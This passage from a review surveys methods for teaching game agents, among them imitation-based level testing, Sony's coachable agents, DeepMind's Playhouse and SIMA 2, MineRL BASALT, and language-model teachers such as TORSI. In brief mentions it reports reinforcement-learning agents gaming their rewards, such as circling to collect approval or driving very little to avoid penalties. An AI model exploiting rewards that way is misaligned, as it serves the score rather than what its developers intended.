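Borovikov and colleagues argue that interactivity can substantially improve on plain behavioral cloning. This is plausible, since Ross and colleagues found that their racing game agent improved with labels for its own mistakes but not with more laps of recorded driving. However, in the 2019 experiments, Borovikov's team compared the taught agents only with random or untaught ones. To measure what interactivity added, they would also have needed to train a character on the same amount of play recorded in advance.

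The work is mainly informative about practical constraints. At 30 frames per second, a game has about 33 milliseconds to compute each frame, and a character's decision can take only about one of them. Lookup tables are fast enough for this. The game's graphics also changed too often during development for an agent to learn from the screen, so the researchers gave it distances, ammunition, health and similar values from inside the game. They used the game's weapon ranges to decide how to round distances.

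### Testing levels while designing them

After changing a level, a designer may wait days or weeks for human testers to play it. *Towards Informed Design and Validation Assistance in Computer Games Using Imitation Learning* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2022), by a later team at Electronic Arts, presents a tool that lets the designer train an agent to test the level instead. The designer plays through the level, watches the agent try, and takes back the controller to correct it. The agent learns using DAgger. The designer can then move a wall and see whether the agent still gets through.

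The researchers compared the tool with two agents trained by reinforcement learning. One received a simple reward for getting closer to the goal. The other received a carefully tuned reward that led it through a series of intermediate goals. There were three tasks:

- **Changed level:** The agent had to press a button to open a door and reach the goal behind it. The researchers then added and removed obstacles.
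- **Complex route:** The agent had to take an elevator, press a button to create a bridge, shoot through a wall and reach the goal, as demonstrated.
- **Unfinished city:** The agent had to follow a demonstrated path through a large city. In the test, the city's layout changed every two seconds.

The table gives averages over five training runs. The path distance measures how far the agent strayed from the demonstrated path, so lower is better. It is roughly the length of the shortest leash that could join two walkers while each follows one of the paths from start to finish.

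| Task | Method | Success | Training time | Success after changes | Path distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed level | Imitation tool | 0.95 | 0.02 hours | 0.96 | 6.84 |
| | Simple reward | 0.91 | 5.00 hours | 0.90 | 8.37 |
| | Tuned reward | 0.95 | 4.48 hours | 0.90 | 8.13 |
| Complex route | Imitation tool | 0.90 | 0.06 hours | not tested | 7.73 |
| | Simple reward | 0.00 | 18.18 hours | not tested | 28.11 |
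| | Tuned reward | 0.92 | 13.56 hours | not tested | 9.53 |
| Unfinished city | Imitation tool | 0.81 | 0.22 hours | 0.78 | 46.07 |
| | Simple reward | 0.00 | 16.49 hours | 0.00 | 80.22 |
| | Tuned reward | 0.86 | 4.12 hours | 0.87 | 16.79 |

In the first task, the tool took little more than a minute to reach the success rate that the tuned reward reached in four and a half hours. That is fast enough to test a change before moving on to the next one. The comparison doesn't cover all the human work, because Sestini and colleagues don't report how long it took to give the demonstrations or to write and adjust the tuned reward.

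In the city, the tuned reward did better. Its success rate was 0.86 against 0.81, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. The difference in path distance was more than that variation would suggest, and the purpose of the task was to follow the demonstrated path. Sestini and colleagues consider the overall results similar and point out that a designer couldn't write such a reward. The intermediate goals probably explain much of the result, since they already show which way to go. Someone who can specify the path that precisely, and can wait four hours, may not need demonstrations.

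The team then surveyed 16 game and level designers from studios of different sizes. All but one rated their knowledge of machine learning as low, very low or none. The designers saw examples of the tool in use and rated, from 1 to 7, how important various features would be in an agent for testing levels.

| Feature | Average importance |
|---|---|
| Exploring beyond the demonstrations to find bugs | 6.81 |
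| Adapting to variations of a situation | 6.50 |
| Explaining when and why it fails | 6.50 |
| Saying when it has enough demonstrations | 6.00 |
| Playing in different styles | 5.87 |
| Allowing adjustments after training | 5.62 |
| Needing few demonstrations | 5.50 |
| Copying the demonstrations exactly | 4.56 |
| Giving the designer control over its behavior | 4.18 |

These answers weaken the case for the tool. Sestini and colleagues prefer imitation to reinforcement learning partly because it gives designers more control and follows their intentions, but designers ranked control and exact copying last. They ranked exploration first, almost unanimously. The average and spread of the ratings are consistent with thirteen 7s and three 6s. Training an agent to imitate its teacher does not encourage it to explore. In the complex-route task, a reinforcement learning agent found another way to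 the goal. This counted against it in that task, but a designer looking for loopholes would want to see it.

About 81% of the designers agreed that automatic testing inside the game editor would be useful. Some of the survey's other percentages don't match a sample of 16 people. For example, 41.1% reportedly thought the method added value compared with scripted agents, which would be 7 out of 17.

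The designers also raised objections. One warned that people play very differently from bots, and another doubted that the method would work in games with more complicated mechanics. A third said that busy level designers wouldn't take the time to give demonstrations, and that showing an agent how to recover from a mistake shouldn't be their job. But DAgger depends on the teacher showing these recoveries. A studio could give this work to a tester, but the designer would then have to wait for someone else again.

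### Styles chosen after training

Sony's coachable agents learn without demonstrations. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that learn many styles before anyone uses them, so that a user can pick one during play. Despite the name, nobody coaches the agents while they learn. The paper's authors include James MacGlashan and Peter Stone, who worked on COACH and TAMER.

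Developers write one reward for the main task and another for each style. The agent's total reward is

r = r(task) + θ₁r₁ + θ₂r₂ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the style rewards and each θ is a weight that sets how much its style matters. The agent receives these weights as part of its observation. Training uses many different weights, so the agent learns which behavior goes with each setting.

For example, a racing agent could take a bend quickly, gaining 5 points for progress but wearing its tires by 2 units, or slowly, gaining 4 points with 0.5 units of wear. If each unit of wear subtracts θ points, the fast option scores 5 − 2θ and the slow one 4 − 0.5θ. The agent should drive fast if θ is below two thirds and slowly if θ is higher. If θ is negative, wear adds points, which led the agent in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 to drift through corners.

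When the Gran Turismo agent saved fuel or tires, it could drive up to 60% longer before a pit stop, but saving as much as possible slowed it by two to three seconds per lap. With tires that normally last ten laps, it could finish a 16-lap race without stopping but lose about 32 to 48 seconds on the track. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long a pit stop takes. Users could also set how much distance the agent kept from other cars. With smaller distances, it won more races but had more collisions.

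The harder test was Horizon Forbidden West, an adventure game in which the heroine Aloy fights animal-like machines with a spear, traps and six other weapons. The researchers defined 18 style rewards, such as one for spear damage and one for damage done while the enemy is burning. In 87% of training fights, only one style had a nonzero weight. When the researchers instead drew all the weights at random for every fight, the agent did much worse, probably because many of the styles conflict.

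The training also reused each stored step of play by calculating the reward under four other randomly chosen settings. For example, if the agent had been asked to set traps in a fight, the program could also score its actions as if it had been asked to use the spear. Without this relabeling, the agent won less often and followed the requested style less closely.

The researchers tested five trained agents in 57,000 fights against 19 types of machine. The style score is the share of damage done in the requested way. For styles that involve removing parts, it is the share of those parts removed.

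| Requested style | Style score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 1.00 |
| Skykiller (a weapon that fires explosive spikes) | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Traps | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Spear and other close combat | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Damage while the enemy is burning | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Damage while the enemy is stunned by shocks | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| Removing canisters | 0.37 | 0.96 |

Most style requests reduced the agent's wins only slightly, but close combat was an exception. As the agent followed that style more strictly, its win rate fell from almost 1.0 to 0.4. The user can choose a point between these extremes by adjusting the style's weight, without retraining the agent.

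Learning many styles at once did little harm. The researchers trained separate specialists for five of the styles. The close-combat specialist won 86% of its fights, which was only slightly better than the general agent. The canister specialist won 65%, compared with the general agent's 96%, perhaps because practising other styles had taught the general agent useful skills.

The agent's behavior also depended heavily on the developers' rewards. It earned points for removing a machine's parts whether it detached or destroyed them, so it blew off several at once with explosives. Against the weakest machines, it sometimes ran out of time. The researchers suspect that parts were worth so much more than the machine's health that the agent chased its enemy looking for the perfect shot. A teacher watching live could have signaled disapproval during training, but with this method a developer has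 to notice the problem, rewrite the reward and train the agent again, which takes about three days.

In return, the user can change the agent's behavior immediately, though only within the range of styles that the developers thought of. When asked for a different weapon, the agent switched within 3.5 decisions on average, or 0.7 seconds. In NERO, the player moves a slider to change what the robots learn, then has to wait for a new generation to learn it. Sony's agent also handled some combinations it had rarely practiced. When asked for both a weapon and a type of elemental ammunition, it did most of its damage with the requested weapon in 15 of 16 cases and with the requested element in 12.

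### From research to released games

The commercial game Black & White learned from its players after release. Stanley and colleagues explain that studios may be reluctant to repeat this because agents that keep learning make the game unpredictable and may pick up strange habits or learn nothing. A studio can avoid these problems by training the characters before release and then fixing their behavior, but those characters can't adapt to a particular player.

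The published work on the newer methods describes research, not deployment. Electronic Arts tested its character training in an unreleased game and its level-testing tool in a purpose-built environment, and neither paper reports that a studio adopted the method. Capobianco and colleagues used two released games, with the studios' permission, but don't describe coachable styles as a feature that players can use. They suggest that such agents could help with quality testing, improve non-player characters or take over from players when a game is too difficult.

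Level testing may be the easiest of these uses to introduce, because an agent's mistake wastes some of a designer's time but never reaches a player. There also seems to be room for it, since 72% of the designers in the Electronic Arts survey said they never relied on automated testing instead of manual testing. To make a case for adoption, a trial would have to count the bugs the agents find and the hours of manual testing they save, neither of which Sestini and colleagues measured.

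## Agents that follow instructions in simulated worlds, and models that take over the teaching

A program can check whether a car has finished a lap or an agent has reached the end of a level, but it can't easily check whether an agent has built a nice house or brought someone the right toy. Google DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives the example of asking an agent to put a ball close to a box. A program that measures distance would give the most points for putting the ball inside the box, but the speaker probably wants it next to the box.

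Even one-word answers are hard to score. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), also from DeepMind, describes a test in which an agent had to name the colors of objects. The researchers couldn't anticipate every correct answer, such as "sky blue" or "cyan" for a blue object, so the agent's low score was a poor measure of its ability. Correcting the scoring of a counting test changed the result by up to 30%, and an agent trained on such faulty scores would learn their errors too.

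For tasks like these, people have to judge the finished work as well as teach the agent. If they misjudge something in the same way in both roles, the test won't show what went wrong in training.

### People at play in the Playhouse

Between 2020 and 2022, DeepMind researchers trained agents in a simulated house full of toys and furniture. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) introduced the first version, the Playroom, and a larger one called the Playhouse followed. Two people played together, a setter who made up tasks and questions and a solver who carried out or answered them. A prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something" kept the setter's requests varied without the researchers having to write each one.

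For the 2021 agent, researchers recorded almost three years of play with about 780,000 different instructions. The agent learned mainly by behavioral cloning from the players who carried out the instructions. When people gave it live instructions, it succeeded just over 70% of the time, about three quarters of the rate for human players in the same role. At first it couldn't follow a request to clear a table, because nobody in the recordings had made one. It learned to do so from about an hour of new demonstrations.

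Copying gives every moment equal weight, although a task may depend on only a few. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) therefore added human judgement. Raters watched recordings from the solver's viewpoint and marked moments of progress or error. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck counted as progress and picking up another toy counted as an error. Raters made about 14 marks per five-minute episode and 5.1 million in total.

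The researchers didn't ask raters to choose the better of two episodes, because free-form episodes differ in their rooms, tasks and conversations. They treated each mark as a comparison between an earlier and a later moment of the same episode. Their reward model gives a utility U to everything that has happened up to a given moment. If there are only positive marks between two moments, training minimizes

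−ln σ(U(later) − U(earlier))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). This is the Bradley-Terry model applied to moments instead of clips. If there are only negative marks, the two utilities swap places. Suppose the model's utility rises by 1.5 when the agent picks up the duck. The loss is 0.20 if the rater marked progress and 1.70 if the rater marked an error.

At each step, the agent's reward is the change in utility. Picking up the duck gives a reward of 1.5, and dropping it gives −1.5 if the utility returns to its previous value. An agent therefore gains no net reward by undoing and repeating the same progress, unlike the agents that walked in circles to collect approval.

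Reinforcement learning needs more practice than people can supervise, so the researchers replayed instructions from recorded setters, who couldn't answer clarifying questions, and let the agent respond freely. The agent also kept learning to copy human play throughout. In new live sessions, people judged it successful 89% of the time, 92% or 93% of the human rate. An agent trained only by imitation did significantly worse. The testers had their own avatars in the house, so they would have had a better chance than the raters of noticing actions that looked right only from the agent's viewpoint.

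The researchers repeated the cycle twice for one skill, building towers of objects. Google DeepMind gives these success rates:

| Who built the towers | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Agent trained by imitation | 28% |
| Agent after one round of feedback | 57% |
| Agent after two rounds | 72% |
| People | 61% |

The two rounds used 121,000 episodes. At five minutes each, that is about 10,000 hours of play, not counting the time raters spent marking the recordings.

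The researchers also trained agents on scripted rewards for six simple skills, such as lifting and counting. These agents did well in scripted tests of the same skills but poorly when people judged them on 162 difficult requests from real sessions. The method of reusing recorded situations comes from *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022). This method gives every agent the same test, whereas researchers can't control what people ask in a live session.

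Marks may also make an agent short-sighted. If raters often mark walking away from the goal as an error, the agent may avoid a necessary detour.

### Minecraft contests without a score

The MineRL BASALT contests tested how well other teams could train agents for tasks of this kind. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) proposed four tasks in Minecraft, a game of exploring and building, chosen because it would be hard to write a reward for them. In the 2022 edition, they were:

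- Find a cave without digging down to it, within 3 minutes.
- Build a beautiful waterfall and move to a good spot for a picture of it, within 5 minutes.
- Build a pen next to a village house with at least two animals of the same kind in it, without harming the village, within 5 minutes.
- Build a house in the style of the village and show it from all sides, within 12 minutes.

Judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world and chose the better agent. The TrueSkill rating system turned these choices into scores. The organizers provided demonstrations, and each team's training program could request up to ten hours of human feedback.

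The table below describes the winning entries, as reported in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) and *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023).

| Entry | Place | Method |
|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | First, 2021 | Handwritten rules for switching between subtasks, an image classifier trained on 82,000 labeled pictures, and navigation copied from demonstrations |
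| Obsidian | Second, 2021 | Imitation only, with the same algorithm for all four tasks |
| NotYourRL | Third, 2021 | Imitation only, after a reward model failed to help |
| GoUp | First, 2022 | Scripts for building, plus trained detectors for caves, animals and flat ground |
| UniTeam | Second, 2022 | Search for the most similar moment in the demonstrations, then copying of the actions that followed |
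| voggite | Third, 2022 | Imitation with extra weight on rare actions, plus some handwritten rules |

None of the top teams in 2021 used live human feedback. NotYourRL had planned to train a reward model on preferences but ran out of time, so it generated them with a rule that always ranked human clips above the agent's, the agent's above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted more than 80% of these preferences correctly but didn't visibly improve the agent. It could have reached that accuracy by recognizing who was playing, without learning what makes a good waterfall.

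In 2022, KAIROS entered a different agent, which did learn from human comparisons. It scored −0.36, about the same as the organizers' imitation baseline at −0.32. GoUp won with 0.73, but the two human players scored 2.17 and 2.43. The contests therefore favored teams that wrote down their own knowledge of the game. They are weak evidence against human feedback, because ten hours for four tasks is far less than the thousands of hours of play used for the Playhouse towers. KAIROS and the other teams also had to make reinforcement learning work with a large pretrained model, which was difficult.

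Human judging has limits. Judges called 28% of the cave comparisons and 44% of the animal-pen comparisons a draw. Milani and colleagues required a written reason for each choice, which helped them discard 417 careless answers, leaving 3,049. The scores are relative to the other entries, so they don't measure how much agents improved from one year to the next. The top three entries of 2021 were so close that Shah and colleagues thought a second evaluation might rank them differently.

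### What people still supply to SIMA 2

Google DeepMind (2024) worked with eight game studios to train and test SIMA, an agent that follows short instructions in commercial games. Its successor, SIMA 2, is built on Gemini, Google's family of models for text and images. SIMA 2 receives pictures of the screen and outputs keyboard and mouse commands. When a user told it to go to the house colored like a ripe tomato, it inferred that this meant the red house.

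According to *SIMA 2* (2025), recordings of human play still make up most of the agent's training data. Some of these recordings come from pairs of setters and solvers, as in the Playhouse. People also suggested most of the tasks for reinforcement learning, judged whether attempts had succeeded, and compared attempts side by side. Gemini added reasoning and dialogue to a small set of recordings, because people rarely explain themselves while they play.

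Where possible, a program checks the result, for example by reading text on the screen. For other tasks, five people rate each video because individual raters don't always agree. On the games used in training, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and nearly as often as people, though it was weaker in combat and gathering resources. The comparison with people somewhat favors the agent, because some tasks had a limit of only three seconds and players lost time to inattention and system delays.

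In a new game, Gemini can also propose tasks and reward attempts, so SIMA 2 can practice without a human teacher. People still influence this process indirectly, because the team collected human ratings partly to calibrate its reward models. Sony's coachable agents have no live teacher either, but developers wrote all their rewards.

### A language model that adjusts rewards

A developer who writes a reward must also decide how much weight to give each part. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's language model o3 choose the weights. Their agent drove a car around a track, and its reward was a weighted sum of four terms: speed, leaving the road, position across the road and following the track.

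The user describes the goal in words, here to drive as fast as possible without leaving the track. The language model proposes four weights, and an agent trains with them. The model then receives a text summary of the results, with figures such as the success rate and average speed, along with all earlier weights and results, and proposes new weights. A human expert also proposed weights from the same summaries. The table gives the share of laps completed.

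| Round | Language model | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 72.4% | 86.8% |
| 4 | 76.8% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 80.4% | 26.0% |

The language model produced a useful agent after one round of feedback, and the expert needed three rounds to do better. In the last round, the expert raised the penalty for leaving the road from 50 to 100, and the car ran out of time in half its attempts. It had probably learned that driving very little was the safest option. The result also varied between random seeds, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points, so some runs did much better than the 26% average.

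The fairest comparison is between the best results, 93.6% for the expert and 80.4% for the model, because a designer would keep the agent from the fourth round. The comparison covers only one expert, one language model and one track. Neither the expert nor the model could watch the car, which removed an advantage that an expert normally has. People also helped the model by explaining in its prompt what each weight does and how to adjust it.

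### TORSI: a slow model teaches a fast one

In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) let a model write the lessons too. They used six types of game that keep running while a model decides what to do: Mario, Snake, Tetris, Temple (dodging obstacles), River (steering and shooting) and Bird (flapping through gaps between pipes). Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure progress towards a fixed target, such as passing 25 pipes in Bird.

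GPT-6.1-sol, a large language model, took about 19 seconds to respond. Jev, a faster model that chooses from a list of actions, took about half a second. When the games paused for each decision, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 43.9 and Jev 28.3. When the games kept running, even good moves were useless if they came too late, so GPT-6.1-sol's average fell to 1.5 and Jev's to 13.5.

Their method, TORSI, uses GPT-6.1-sol as the teacher and Jev as the player. Each game type has ten tasks for learning, ten for validation and ten for the final test. One round works like this:

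1. Jev plays the learning tasks at normal speed, and a program records what it observed, what it did and how late each action was.
2. GPT-6.1-sol analyzes the failures. It returns to saved moments in the games and tries other actions while the game is paused or slowed down.
3. It writes draft instructions. Jev tries them on learning tasks at normal speed, and GPT-6.1-sol revises them.
4. Jev plays the validation tasks with the finished instructions. They replace the old ones only if the average score rises.
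5. The next round starts from the failures that remain.

In Mario, one lesson was to release the jump button before starting another jump. In Snake, one was to keep an escape route open instead of chasing food into a dead end. Jev never changes, because all the learning is in the text it receives. It also gets no help from GPT-6.1-sol during play.

The table gives the scores on the test tasks, averaged over three runs.

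| Game | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 21.78 | 25.02 | 23.07 | 25.02 |
| Snake | 14.98 | 19.41 | 26.59 | 26.59 |
| Tetris | 17.73 | 18.76 | 27.77 | 27.77 |
| Temple | 10.86 | 24.90 | 23.10 | 24.90 |
| River | 8.63 | 13.71 | 24.87 | 24.87 |
| Bird | 7.07 | 14.27 | 16.00 | 16.00 |
| Average | 13.51 | 19.35 | 23.57 | 24.19 |

The second round's instructions for Mario and Temple failed validation, and the test scores confirm that rejecting them was right. Rejecting them made only a small difference to the average, which would have been 23.57 with the second round's instructions everywhere. Validation on ten tasks is also a rough guide to test performance. In Temple, the first round's instructions scored 47 in validation but 25 in the test.

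Trying out the corrections mattered more. When GPT-6.1-sol wrote instructions from the recorded failures alone, the average score after one round was 13.1, slightly below the starting score. The average was 14.1 when only GPT-6.1-sol ran experiments, 13.1 when only Jev ran trials, and 19.4 when both did. Using both also gave more practice in total, so the benefit may not come entirely from combining them.

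In this loop, people chose the games, the targets and the actions that Jev could select, but a model did all the teaching by finding the mistakes, working out the corrections and writing the lessons. Pan and colleagues compared TORSI with three other automatic methods, whose averages ranged from 13.2 to 16.6. They did not compare it with a human teacher.

### Human and model teachers compared

The systems in this section divide the work between people and models in different ways.

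| System | People supply | A model supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Playhouse agent, 2022 | Demonstrations, instructions, marks and final judgement | Predictions of the raters' marks |
| SIMA 2 | Most of the recorded play, many of the tasks, and ratings | Reasoning and dialogue, and in new games also tasks and rewards |
| Racing agent | The parts of the reward, the goal and the choice of statistics | The weights |
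| TORSI | Games, scoring and available actions | The lessons |

Model teachers can be cheap. Both rounds of TORSI cost $24.39 in usage fees, or about $4 per game type, while the human feedback for one of Christiano and colleagues' Atari games cost about $36. The jobs were very different, though, because the Atari agent started from nothing and Jev could already understand written instructions. At the US minimum wage, the 10,000 hours of play behind the Playhouse towers would cost about $73,000. A model could save the most there, but nobody has shown that one could have done the same teaching. These figures exclude the time engineers spent building the systems.

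It is less clear which kind of teacher is more consistent. In the racing experiment, the language model changed the weights gradually and the expert made larger jumps. Afonso and colleagues see this as a difference in strategy, and the expert's jumps did lead to the best agent. A language model doesn't get tired or bored, but it may still give different answers to the same question. Afonso and colleagues report only one series of proposals from the model, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would choose similar weights again.

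A crowd of human teachers can outvote one member's mistake, but asking the same model fifty times won't correct a mistake it always makes. The risk of uncorrected mistakes is greater when related models do several jobs, as when Gemini sets SIMA 2's tasks and rewards its attempts. If the agent and the model that scores it both mistake one object for another, the agent will earn a reward for the wrong action.

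DeepMind's Playhouse experiments tested whether a model could serve as a setter. The researchers trained some agents on recorded requests from human setters and others on requests from a model that imitated those setters. People who tested the agents live rated both groups about equally. The agents trained with the model setter did significantly worse on the 162 difficult requests, but the two groups did equally well on an easier set. The model may have produced too few of the unusual questions that people ask when they try to challenge an agent.

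A model's lessons can also suit one agent and harm another. When Pan and colleagues gave Jev's instructions to StartLux 4B, its average score rose from 12.2 to 25.1, although about four fifths of the gain came from Temple. The larger StartLux 27B improved on average, but its Tetris score fell from 33.1 to 24.1. TORSI had validated the instructions only for Jev, so a developer should repeat the validation for each new agent.

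Human teachers' knowledge of what players want is the hardest thing for a model to replace. A language model has learned from a great deal of human writing and can probably describe a beautiful waterfall, but players may not like the one its agent builds. None of these experiments compared human and model teachers on a task of that kind. The racing model received only statistics, so it could not have detected that a car drove fast but looked ridiculous.

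TORSI can reject bad lessons because its games keep score. For the waterfall task, a developer would need people to do that check, for instance by comparing videos of the agent before and after each update. BASALT's judges often couldn't choose between two videos, so each check might need many pairs.
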